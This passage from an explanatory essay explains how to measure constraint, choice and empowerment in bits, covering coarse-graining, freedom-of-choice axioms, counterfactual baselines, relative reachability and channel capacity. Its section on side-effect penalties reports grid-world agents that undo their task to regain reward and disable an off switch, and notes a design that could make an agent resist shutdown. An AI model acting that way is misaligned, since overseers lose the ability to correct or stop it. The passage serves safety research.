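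Coarse-graining has a similar effect. If we divide the trolley's phase space into cells one metre long and one metre per second high, the square at the start fills one cell, and the strip ten seconds later passes through eleven. The coarse-grained variety has grown from 0 to 3.46 bits, while the area has stayed the same. J. Willard Gibbs, who introduced the idea, compared it to stirring ink into water. The ink keeps its volume but spreads into threads so fine that all the water looks tinted. *Foundations of a Finite Non-Equilibrium Statistical Thermodynamics* (2022) notes a drawback of coarse-graining, that the volume of a cell becomes an extra constant in the theory and shifts every entropy by a fixed amount. As with the ruler, the shift cancels when one entropy is subtracted from another.

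*Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) argues that an increase of entropy under a given coarse-graining is a substantial physical fact, even if people choose the coarse-graining. Some physicists have instead dismissed the growth as an artefact of the cells. The trolley example supports the paper's view, because the trolley's motion stretches the strip and the cells only make the stretching countable.

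Coarse-graining can still discard information that matters later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* discusses the spin-echo experiment, which Erwin Hahn published in 1950. Atomic nuclei in a magnetic field start in step and drift out of step until their combined signal vanishes. A radio pulse then reverses their relative positions, and the signal returns. A description that had already lumped the nuclei together as disordered would not predict this echo. Philosophers disagree about how far this undermines coarse-graining in general. For measuring a reachable future, the experiment implies that states should share a cell only if they lead to similar later states.

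### Very long horizons

In an ergodic system, almost every trajectory eventually spends time in each region of the state space in proportion to the region's size. *Defining optimization* observes that optimization is in some sense impossible in such a system, because all trajectories eventually spread out, and that it may therefore be a temporary property of a trajectory. The same applies to constraint, because over a long enough horizon both futures cover the whole space and the difference between them vanishes, just as every cell of the ten-by-ten maze scored the same at a hundred steps. The bottle is ergodic only if its cap can eventually fail, since a permanent cap would keep the water in one part of the state space.

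The size also depends on whether one counts the positions possible at a single moment or all those possible up to the horizon. Suppose a point moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. It comes arbitrarily close to every point on the circle, and the system is ergodic. But if the point starts somewhere in an arc one degree wide, its possible positions at any later step still form an arc one degree wide. They cover the circle only if one counts every position up to the horizon. The possible positions at a single moment spread out only if the system is mixing, which is a stronger condition than being ergodic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many systems that statistical mechanics describes successfully are not even ergodic, and that a mixing system becomes fully mixed only in the limit of infinite time. A difference that vanishes in the limit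 may therefore last through any horizon of practical interest.

### Is the size a fact about the world?

Some researchers in agent foundations conclude that a reachable future is part of an observer's model. A system follows only one trajectory, so the other states in its future are states that someone considers possible, and the probabilities express that person's uncertainty. On this view, even the claim that an optimizer aims at a small target depends on a model. They don't see this as a defect, because they want to know when treating something as an optimizer helps to predict it.

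Others want a measure of optimization to describe the world. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that reviews several ways of measuring optimization in bits, complains that if the lumps reflect only our uncertainty, we seem to be saying that ice cubes melt because we become less certain of their state.

Goldstein and colleagues make a similar objection using the example of a battery-powered heater in an isolated room. Nobody knows whether the heater is on. After ten minutes, the entropy of the room is S₁ if the heater is off and a higher value, S₃, if it is on. An observer who gives the two cases equal probability calculates an entropy of (S₁ + S₃)/2 + k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If S₁ and S₃ differ enough, this value lies between them and is wrong whether the heater is on or off.

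Their alternative is Boltzmann's entropy, which is k times the logarithm of the volume of all states that look the same as the actual one on a large scale. They admit that "looking the same" depends partly on people, who choose which quantities to measure and how finely. But they argue that the choice matters less as the number of particles grows, and that the result is an objective answer to a question people happen to care about.

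This seems the right way to read Ashby's semaphore as well. The number 36 depends on the observer, but it is fixed by the arms, the distance and human eyesight, so nobody can alter it by changing their mind. Claims about states that do not happen can also be tested, at least when the situation is repeatable. Another commenter suggests testing what a tidying robot does to a room by setting up the same mess twice and recording what happens with the robot and without it. Uncertainty about the starting state is different, because looking at the state reduces it.

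A more radical proposal in the same thread replaces sets of possibilities with the Kolmogorov complexity of a single state, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of that state. An ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water because a crystal's regular arrangement can be described more briefly, and the commenter considers this difference a fact about the world. Under this proposal, a system is undergoing optimization if the complexity of its state is falling.

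According to *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015), Charles Bennett proposed Kolmogorov complexity as the entropy of a single microscopic state. This still requires choosing a resolution, because phase space must be divided finely enough to write the state as a string of digits. No program can calculate the complexity of every string, and in practice physicists estimate it from Boltzmann's entropy, which again requires choosing which microscopic states count as looking the same.

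Reversibility causes a further problem. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* explains that anyone who knows the initial state, the rule and the number of steps can calculate the later state, so its complexity changes extremely slowly. Specifying a million steps takes only about 20 bits, apart from a fixed amount for the rule. Under a reversible rule, one can also calculate the earlier state from the later one, and *Causality* (2016) concludes that the complexity of a closed system's state can fall only by a limited amount. Freezing a gram of water removes roughly 10²³ bits from the water, and nearly all of that has to go into the surroundings. Kolmogorov complexity therefore also reflects the freezing only if one looks at the water separately.

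### Counting options in economics

Economists met the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, leaving aside how good the options are. They started from three axioms:

- All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
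- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- If two sets both lack some option, adding it to both leaves their ranking unchanged, and so does taking it away again.

They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, which is to count the options. They called this principle naive themselves.

A choice of transport shows how the proof works and what is wrong with the result. By the first axiom, having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a blue car. By the third, adding a red car to both sets keeps them equal, so a train and a red car offer as much freedom as a blue car and a red car. Exchanging options one at a time shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and by the second axiom, larger sets offer more freedom than smaller ones. But a traveller with two cars that differ only in colour has hardly any choice of transport, yet both cars count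 in full, just as the two halves of the bedroom did.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which one produces the result. If the second requires only that an extra option never reduces freedom, only one more ranking becomes possible, in which all sets are equal. If the third applies to adding options but not to removing them, a ranking can also count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. None of these rankings distinguishes the train from the blue car, and Foster identifies the first axiom as the key to the result.

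One reply is to group similar options and count the groups. The two cars then count as one option, and the train and a car count as two. This is coarse-graining again, and it is hard to apply when options differ by small steps. Points a centimetre apart on a track are similar, but the ends of the track are not, so someone has to decide where one group stops.

Using distances between options avoids the sharp boundaries. The first option counts as 1, and each further option adds its distance from the nearest one already in the set. If the cars are 0.1 apart and each is 1 away from the train, the two cars score 1.1, the train and the red car score 2, and all three score 2.1. The third axiom no longer holds, because adding the red car raises the score by 1 when the set contains only the train, but by 0.1 when it contains only the blue car. Splitting an option into two near-identical ones now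 changes the score little, but the measure needs a separate way to determine the distances.

Foster also considers a person who doesn't yet know what they will prefer. One set then offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every preference the person might have. For someone who will never care about colour, the second car adds no freedom. If the person might have any order of preference, two sets can be compared only when one contains the other.

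Foster calls set inclusion the most basic ranking of freedom, and severely incomplete. But it is also the only comparison that no change of description can reverse. However one splits, lumps or weights the states, a set never has a smaller count or volume than a set it contains. (Its entropy can be smaller, since a wide future may be concentrated on one outcome.) Open water can reach every place that capped water can, so the capped future is never larger, although the difference in bits depends on the description. The vacuum cleaner's two futures have no room in common, so which one is larger depends on which stopping places count as different.

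## How much constraint does a process impose?

Divide a room into a million small cells and follow one parcel of water, small enough to fit in a single cell. If the bottle is open, the parcel could be in any of the 1,000,000 cells a month from now. If the cap is on, it could be in any of the 1,000 cells inside the bottle. With the open bottle as the baseline, the constraint is

C = log₂ N(baseline) − log₂ N(process acting) = log₂ 1,000,000 − log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits.

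The cap has halved the parcel's future almost ten times over.

### Horizon, likelihood and number of parts

The figure of 9.97 bits is for a one-month horizon. If water from the open bottle could have reached 50,000 cells after an hour, the constraint at one hour is 5.64 bits. The constraint keeps rising until the water could be anywhere in the room, then stays level as long as the room stays shut and the cap holds.

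Counting cells also gives full weight to outcomes that would hardly ever have happened without the cap. Suppose the open bottle stands on a quiet shelf, and the parcel has a 90 percent probability of staying inside it and otherwise ends up anywhere else in the room. The entropy of the parcel's position is then 11.43 bits, compared with 9.97 bits with the cap on, so the constraint measured by entropy is only 1.47 bits.

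The constraint on several parcels depends on whether they move independently. Ten independent parcels have ten times the constraint of one, 99.7 bits, because their possibilities multiply. Ten parcels frozen into a lump have about 9.97 bits in total, since the position of one fixes the positions of the rest. Dependence can also raise the total. If 1,000 parcels fill the bottle, one to a cell, their separate constraints add up to 9,966 bits, but their joint constraint is 11,401 bits. This is because the bottle has 1,000 cells open to the first parcel, 999 to the second and only one to the last, while in the open room the parcels already placed hardly reduce the cells left for the others.

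C can be negative. If a walker can reach 200 squares on an island and a new bridge to the mainland adds 800 more, the bridge's constraint on the walker is log₂ 200 − log₂ 1,000, or −2.32 bits. If the same bridge limits a tall ship to 100 of the 400 stretches of river it could sail before, its constraint on the ship is 2 bits. The constraint therefore depends on both the process and the system.

### Setting a variable and observing it

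Both sizes in the formula describe what happens when someone adds or removes the process. Comparing cases where it happens to be present with cases where it is absent can give the wrong sign.

A dog might turn up in any of 64 plots in a village on restless days, but it stays in the four plots around its kennel on sleepy days. A closed gate keeps it within the 16 plots of its own garden. The owner closes the gate on restless days and leaves it open on sleepy ones, so a neighbour who keeps a record will find the dog in 16 different plots when the gate is closed and in four when it is open. This suggests a constraint of −2 bits, as if closing the gate widened the dog's range. If the owner instead tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to close the gate, the neighbour would find the dog in 16 plots when the gate is closed and in 64 when it is open, a constraint of 2 bits.

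The coin is an intervention because it sets the gate from outside, breaking the link between the gate and the dog's mood. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable to the value x in this way, rather than observing that it has that value. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, compares measures based on such interventions to randomized trials, which separate a treatment's effect from the reasons people had for taking it. *An information integration theory of consciousness* applies the idea to parts of a brain by replacing one part with independent sources of noise. Nothing else influences the noise, so any entropy it shares with another part must come from its effect on that part.

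### Choosing the baseline

Even an ideal experiment has to compare the process with its absence, which can mean several things. Suppose a pilot is taking a boat across an estuary and will have it in one of four berths at noon. The shore has 64 places where a boat could end up.

| Baseline | What happens instead | Places at noon | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | The pilot never comes to work, and the owner sends a substitute who uses any of eight berths | 8 | 1 bit |
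| Scrambled | The wheel and throttle move at random | 64 | 4 bits |
| Idle | The pilot boards but touches nothing, and the boat stays tied up | 1 | −2 bits |
| Stepwise idle | The pilot works until 11.30 and then lets go, and the boat drifts | 16 | 2 bits |

The same crossing imposes anything from −2 to 4 bits of constraint, depending on the baseline. The removal baseline includes other people's reactions to the pilot's absence, which the idle baseline leaves out. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) draws this distinction for artificial agents, whose mere presence can influence their surroundings. The figure for the scrambled baseline depends on what one scrambles, since a pilot who shuffled the usual movements into a new order might stay closer to the route than one who moved the controls at random.

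The stepwise idle baseline, from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), compares acting with not acting at each step, starting from the state the process has already brought about. The result depends on when the comparison is made. Once the boat is in its berth, for example, letting go of the controls changes almost nothing. One could also compare the pilot with one who steers without looking, and there are theorems for this baseline that relate extra constraint to the use of information.

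### A stronger player in reserve

Removal and scrambling both fail badly in a case from Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapted it from thought experiments about moral responsibility. In those, a woman decides to shoot a man and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she could not have done anything else.

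In Filan's version, he is playing Go and working out which moves will help him win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts playing terrible moves. Removing Filan, or rearranging his parts at random, would therefore make his side more likely to win. A definition that compares the actual result with what would happen in his absence would imply that he is optimizing to lose.

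Suppose Filan wins 70 percent of such games and Shin, his reserve, would win 99 percent. The entropy of the result is 0.88 bits with Filan playing and 0.08 bits without him, so his constraint on the result is −0.80 bits. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, distinguish two components of causation that help explain this negative value. A cause is sufficient to the degree that the effect follows when the cause occurs, here 0.7. It is necessary to the degree that the effect fails when the cause is absent, here 0.01. One measure they review, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, adds the two and subtracts 1. The result is −0.29, which classes Filan's playing as something that prevents a win, because with Shin in reserve his skill is almost entirely unnecessary.

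A commenter replied that the result may be right. If Filan's goal is for his side to win, he fails to pursue it unless he hands over to Shin. His play might still be strong optimization for another goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. Taken to an extreme, this reasoning would make everything a perfect optimizer of whatever it does, so the commenter would allow only goals with a simple description.

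The remaining issue is that Filan doesn't know about Shin. The commenter's own example is a woman who has spent her life in a room with one button. She has overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it actually destroys them. If we judge her by results, she is an optimizer for destroying paintings. The commenter sees no natural way to avoid this conclusion except to judge an agent by its own beliefs, which someone would first have to extract.

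A simpler repair is to keep Shin out of the game in both cases. Without a reserve, removing Filan forfeits the game, so his contribution has the right sign again. But this requires someone to decide which parts of the surroundings count as reserves, and in a body or a power grid nearly everything has some backup. The removal baseline correctly measures the difference Filan's presence makes, but it is a poor measure of what he is doing. Filan thinks the definition in *The ground of optimization* applies to this case, at least against a weaker opponent. That definition is based on a system's tendency to move from many starting states towards a small target set despite disturbances, and does not involve the player's absence.

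### Relative reachability

A difference in size also misses the loss when a process closes some options and opens the same number of others. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) propose a measure that detects it. They wanted to stop agents that learn from rewards from doing needless damage on the way to a goal, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path. Their agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty proportional to the distance d between its current state s and a baseline state s′.

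The penalty starts from the reachability of one state from another:

R(s; x) = the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy for getting from s to x,

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount of at most 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), R is simply the probability of ever arriving. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states in the state space S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ).

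Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a room with two vases, which has four states: both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the first state, an agent can reach all four. Once it has broken the first vase, it can reach only two. It has lost half the state space, so d is 1/2 and the constraint is 1 bit. If the baseline is instead that the second vase breaks, two states are reachable either way, so the constraint is zero. But the state with only the second vase broken is reachable in the baseline and not after the agent breaks the first vase, so d is 1/4.

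Relative reachability also differs in scale, because it is a fraction of the whole state space and can't exceed 1. Capping the bottle gives 0.999. Moving the parcel to a capped vial with only ten cells gives 0.99999, which is barely higher, although the constraint rises from 9.97 to 16.6 bits. The measure also ignores gains, so the bridge to the island scores zero instead of a negative number.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in small grid worlds with three baselines: the starting state, idle from the start, and stepwise idle.

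- **Sushi.** A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because once the customer eats it no state with the sushi intact is reachable. Both idle baselines prevented this.
- **Vase.** The agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had been idle from the start, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With a discount, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise idle baseline it left the vase alone.
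- **Box.** The agent can push a box into a corner, where it will stick, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Neither push is exactly reversible. An older penalty, which depends only on whether the baseline state is still reachable, was therefore at its maximum for both, and the agent took the short route. Relative reachability made the corner more expensive, and the agent avoided it under all three baselines.

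The stepwise idle baseline came out best, but two years later the same group argued against it in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise penalty, with its effects projected forward, applies when the agent opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The idle baseline instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had stayed idle at home. A broken vase then still counts against the agent, which gives it a reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends the idle baseline.

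This brings back the problem of the agent returning the vase to the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggested rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent would lose reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent the undoing might also outweigh other damage, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that the agent would gain a reason to resist being switched off. They consider the problem unsolved.

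The same two groups disagree about what a baseline is for. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash. The 2018 paper noted that if doing nothing is the baseline, a stepwise penalty would ignore coffee spilled in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should be a safe policy, which is hard to design for tasks that need continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues hold in the 2020 paper that it should represent whatever happens by default, however bad, so that the agent isn't blamed for it. The second view is better for measuring constraint, because keeping a car on the road narrows its future, and a baseline in which the car already stays on the road would leave out the driver's contribution.

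Sensitive surroundings cause trouble for both. If every movement of the agent eventually changes the weather, then every action leads far from the idle baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that a strong penalty would stop such an agent from doing anything, while a weak one would fail to prevent real damage. A coarser description helps only partly, because it still includes the change in the weather.

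Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight, regardless of its importance, and requires the reachability between every pair of states. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 states, which make over a million pairs. The measure also ignores gains in reachability. In a test with an off switch, an agent with an idle baseline disabled the switch, because staying on only added to what it could reach. Penalizing gains as well as losses stopped this, but it also discourages an agent from making improvements.

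Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of goals, and penalizes both gains and losses in how well the agent could pursue each goal. Relative reachability is a special case of this approach if only losses count. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on attainable utility preservation.

### Effective information

Effective information measures how strongly a system's present state determines its next one. Hoel traces it to work by the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns in 2003. An experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often, notes what follows, and calculates the mutual information between the state before and the state after. Hoel writes it as

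EI = (1/n) Σ D( next state after do(xᵢ) ‖ next state averaged over all settings ),

where D is the KL divergence and the sum runs over the n states. Each term is the difference that one particular starting state makes. The table compares it with constraint for four rules on a system of four states. The constraint here is the 2 bits of four equally likely states minus the entropy of the next state.

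| Rule | Effective information | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Each state leads to a different state (a permutation) | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| All four states lead to the same state | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Every state leads to any of the four at random | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two states lead to any of the first three at random, and two lead to the fourth | 1 bit | 0.21 bits |

A permutation does not reduce the number of possible states, and anyone who knows the present state can predict the next one. A map that sends all four states to one reduces that number as far as possible, so the starting state does not affect the outcome.

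Hoel's breakdown of effective information shows exactly how the two measures are related:

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy).

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single successor and 0 when every successor is equally likely. Degeneracy measures how much the states converge on the same successors. The constraint in the table is degeneracy multiplied by log₂ n. So at a given level of determinism, each extra bit of constraint reduces effective information by one bit.

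Effective information and constraint can differ widely, as the bottle cap shows. In this test, the parcel starts in each of the million cells equally often and is left for a month, long enough to lose all trace of its exact starting point. With the bottle open, its final position doesn't depend on where it started, so effective information is zero. With the cap on, the parcel stays on the side of the cap where it started. But only one start in a thousand is inside the bottle, so effective information is just 0.011 bits, while the cap's constraint on a parcel in the bottle is 9.97 bits.

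When the same capped room is described with only two states, inside and outside, effective information rises to one bit. Hoel calls such a rise causal emergence, and Comolatti and Hoel report finding it in more than a dozen measures of causation. Critics have questioned the use of equally likely interventions to calculate effective information. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) defends this choice on the grounds that it makes the result depend only on the system's dynamics, not on which states the system usually visits.

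In the capped room, though, the jump comes entirely from the choice of interventions. Weighting a million cells equally starts the parcel inside the bottle in one trial in a thousand, while weighting two states equally starts it there in half the trials. An experimenter who kept the detailed description but started half the trials inside the bottle would also find 1 bit, which is the channel capacity from the parcel's starting cell to its later one.

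## How much of its future can an agent choose?

In the capped room, the experimenter or chance decided where the parcel of water started. If an agent sets the input instead, the channel's capacity is the agent's empowerment. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced this measure to evaluate how good a situation is for any animal or machine, without specifying a goal. In the paper's examples, an agent has more options when it has more money, a higher rank among chimpanzees, or more mobility in the board game Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player.

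### The definition

Suppose an agent takes n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and then reads its sensor, S. Its n-step empowerment is

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S),

where the maximum runs over every probability distribution the agent could use to pick its sequence of actions.

Because E is a maximum, it doesn't depend on the agent's habits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that remains. They use an independent source of randomness to choose the actions, which is the same kind of intervention as flipping a coin to decide whether to close the dog's gate.

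The output is a sensor reading because empowerment is meant to measure control that the agent can perceive. *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005) gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives any effect of the firing, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment. Anyone who prefers an outsider's view can let S be the full state of the world.

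Salge and colleagues prove in a few lines that empowerment reduces to a count in a world with separate states and no noise. Mutual information can be written as

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

Without noise, the action sequence determines the reading, so H(S|A) is zero and the empowerment E is the maximum of H(S). If the agent can reach N different readings, H(S) is at most log₂ N, and it equals log₂ N when all N are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reading and choosing among those N sequences uniformly at random, so E = log₂ N. On the open grid, the agent needs only 61 of the 3,125 five-step sequences, one for each reachable reading, and its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits.

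### Noise separates choice from reach

Suppose a lift has two buttons, one for each of two floors, and each button sends it to the wrong floor 10% of the time. Both floors are reachable, so the count gives 1 bit. The capacity, from the formula for errors that affect both inputs alike, is

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits.

An agent can have less choice even when its reachable set is larger. Suppose a second lift has four buttons for four floors, goes to the requested floor half the time, and otherwise stops at one of the other three at random. Its passenger has 0.21 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit for a passenger in a reliable lift with two floors.

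These fractions of a bit are capacities, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that a capacity describes what is possible over many repeated uses. Someone who rode the first lift a thousand times could use the floors to send a message of about 530 bits almost without error, by building redundancy into the message. On a single ride, they have a 90% chance of reaching the right floor. For a single important decision, that chance is probably the more useful figure.

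### Why the best distribution and not a random one

Calculating the mutual information with all action sequences equally likely is easier than finding the capacity, but it can give a much lower value. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example in which an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With all actions equally likely, the mutual information is 0.056 nats, which the paper gives as about 0.05. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) The capacity is 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, because the agent can choose the unusual action half the time. The 98 redundant actions don't affect the capacity because they add no new outcomes.

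Longer horizons make the problem worse. In another of their examples, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other sends it to a state it can never leave. Over one step, both measures are 1 bit. Over five steps, all but one of the 32 action sequences end in the trap, so the mutual information under random choice falls to about 0.2 bits. The capacity stays at 1 bit because the agent can still choose whether to enter the trap.

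Jung and colleagues add that an agent without a controller has no default distribution over actions, so one has to be chosen. Capacity is the right choice for measuring what a well-informed agent could do. For an agent that presses buttons at random, 0.056 nats is the better description.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With noise, the best distribution is usually not obvious. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published a method for finding it in 1972, and empowerment researchers have used it from the beginning. It works as follows:

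1. Give every action sequence a the same probability p(a). Other starting values also work as long as none is zero, since step 3 only multiplies the probabilities.
2. For each sequence, calculate how distinctive its results are: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ ( p(s|a)/p(s) ), where p(s) is the overall probability of reading s under the current distribution. This is the KL divergence of the future after a from the average future.
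3. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then divide all of them by their total so that they add up to 1.
4. Recalculate d(a) and average it over the new distribution. This average is the estimate of E. Return to step 3 unless the estimate has almost stopped changing.

With Jung and colleagues' 100 actions, every p(a) starts at 0.01. The unusual action has d = log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and each of the others has 0.0145 bits. Step 3 multiplies the probability of the unusual action by 100, which gives 1, and the other 99 also add up to 1. Dividing by the total, 2, gives the unusual action a probability of one half. Every d is now 1 bit, so the estimate is 1 bit, and further rounds change nothing.

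Noisy cases take more rounds. Suppose an agent can push a stuck door, which opens it half the time, or wait, which leaves it shut. The probability of pushing starts at 50%, drops to 46% after one round and 44% after two, and approaches 40%. The best distribution gives pushing a lower probability than waiting because the result of a push is less informative. The capacity is 0.32 bits, only slightly more than the 0.31 bits for equal probabilities. After each round, the true capacity lies between the average of d and the largest d, which limits how far off the estimate can be.

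The computing time depends mainly on the number of action sequences. For continuous states, Jung and colleagues replace the sum in step 2 with an average over random samples. The number of operations in each round is then proportional to the number of samples times the square of the number of sequences. Five possible actions at each of five steps give 3,125 sequences, and therefore nearly ten million pairs. Salge and colleagues point out that all the applications in that paper had to run offline, so the method can't be used to control a robot as it moves.

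### Continuous systems and water-filling

Empowerment is not a useful measure in a continuous system without noise. If an agent can set a position to any real number and read it back exactly, it can transmit unlimited information, so its empowerment is infinite. If it has a finite list of actions instead, they nearly always lead to slightly different states, so every situation has the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of actions.

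Dividing the states into cells makes the figures finite but can make equivalent states look different. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1 or 2, while from 1.0 every move leaves it at 1. The agent seems to have more choice at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere.

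Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, developed a much faster method, which treats the system as approximately linear. It assumes that

S = TA + Z,

where A is the list of actions, Z is random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the matrix T describes how strongly each action affects each part of the state. The actions also need a limit, since large enough actions would drown out any noise. The usual one is a limit P on the average of the squared actions, which engineers call power.

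One first rescales the state so that the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. A standard operation on matrices, the singular value decomposition, then splits T into separate channels. Each consists of one pattern of action that moves the state in one direction, with a gain σᵢ. If channel i receives power Pᵢ, the total capacity is

Σ ½ log₂ (1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ).

(Salge and colleagues print σᵢ where the square belongs. The formula in Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, gives the square.)

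The best way to divide P among the channels works like pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor, where the floor under channel i has height 1/σᵢ². The floor is lowest under the most responsive channel, so water collects there first and spreads to the next channel when the level reaches its floor. The depth of water over each channel is its share of the power, so a channel whose floor stays dry gets none.

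Suppose the one-kilogram trolley's motor can use one unit of control energy on average over one second, and the noise is about 10 centimetres in position and 10 centimetres per second in speed. The two channels correspond to the long and short axes of the tilted ellipse of reachable states, and their floors are at 0.008 and 0.152 respectively. One unit of energy raises the level to 0.58, so the long axis gets 0.57 units and the short axis gets 0.43. The empowerment is 4.07 bits, as if the motor could reliably choose among 17 outcomes. With only 0.1 units of energy, the level stays below the higher floor, so all the energy goes to the long axis and the empowerment is 1.89 bits.

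This also explains how empowerment relates to the volume of the ellipse. When energy is plentiful, the channels get nearly equal shares of it, and empowerment is close to the logarithm of the volume plus a constant. When energy is scarce, empowerment depends only on the longest axis.

The result also depends on which parts of the state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a second matrix to select the components an agent seeks to control. If only the trolley's position counts, empowerment with one unit of energy is 2.55 bits.

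Changing the power limit can reverse which of two states has the higher empowerment. Suppose the system responds in one direction with a gain of 2 in the first state, and in two directions with a gain of 1.5 each in the second. With a power of 0.5, the first state has an empowerment of 0.79 bits and the second 0.64 bits. With a power of 10, they have 2.68 and 3.61 bits. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum with a motor. Their controller repeatedly chose the push that led to the highest empowerment. With a weak motor and a suitable time step, it swung the pendulum up and balanced it. With a stronger motor, a new region of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the pendulum stayed there. They acknowledge that fixed upper and lower limits on each action would often describe a real motor better than a limit on average power, but they knew of no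 direct way to calculate the capacity under such limits.

The linear approximation also smooths out sudden changes, such as a new object coming within reach. It normally describes the effect of small pushes on an agent that is otherwise doing nothing, so it works poorly for an agent that has to make a large movement. Chung and colleagues instead calculate the effect of small changes to a planned sequence of actions, and improve the plan at the same time. In their simulation, a one-legged hopping robot that had fallen got up into a crouch and kept its balance, while a controller using the standard calculation failed to stabilize it.

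### Fixed sequences, reactions and whole trajectories

So far the agent has fixed all its actions in advance, which is known as a blind policy, or open-loop in control theory. With a sighted, or closed-loop, policy, the agent can respond to what happens along the way. In a world without noise, this feedback makes no difference to an agent that knows where it starts, because it can predict everything it will see. Salge and colleagues expected little difference in most other cases too, though they cite an example in which feedback did increase empowerment.

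The difference can be large when the useful action depends on something the agent learns on the way. Suppose a visitor faces ten doors, of which one is unlocked. After the first step a light shows which one it is, and then the visitor must try a door. The four ways of calculating empowerment give these results:

| | Final state only (inside or outside) | Whole trajectory, including the light |
|---|---|---|
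| Door fixed in advance | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Door chosen after seeing the light | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If the visitor picks a door in advance, every choice has the same 10% chance of success, so the choice has no influence on whether the visitor gets in. Recording the light raises the measured influence from zero to 0.47 bits, because the record then shows whether the chosen door was the unlocked one. A visitor who can respond to the light can choose whether to get in or stay out.

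Calculating the capacity for sighted policies requires more than ordinary mutual information, which also includes the influence of the observations on the actions. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever it rains creates plenty of mutual information between umbrellas and rain without controlling the weather. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, removes this. For actions A and later observations O, it is

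I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁),

where Oₜ is the observation that follows action Aₜ. Each term is what the actions so far reveal about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already revealed. For the umbrella, if each day's weather is independent of the last, every term is zero.

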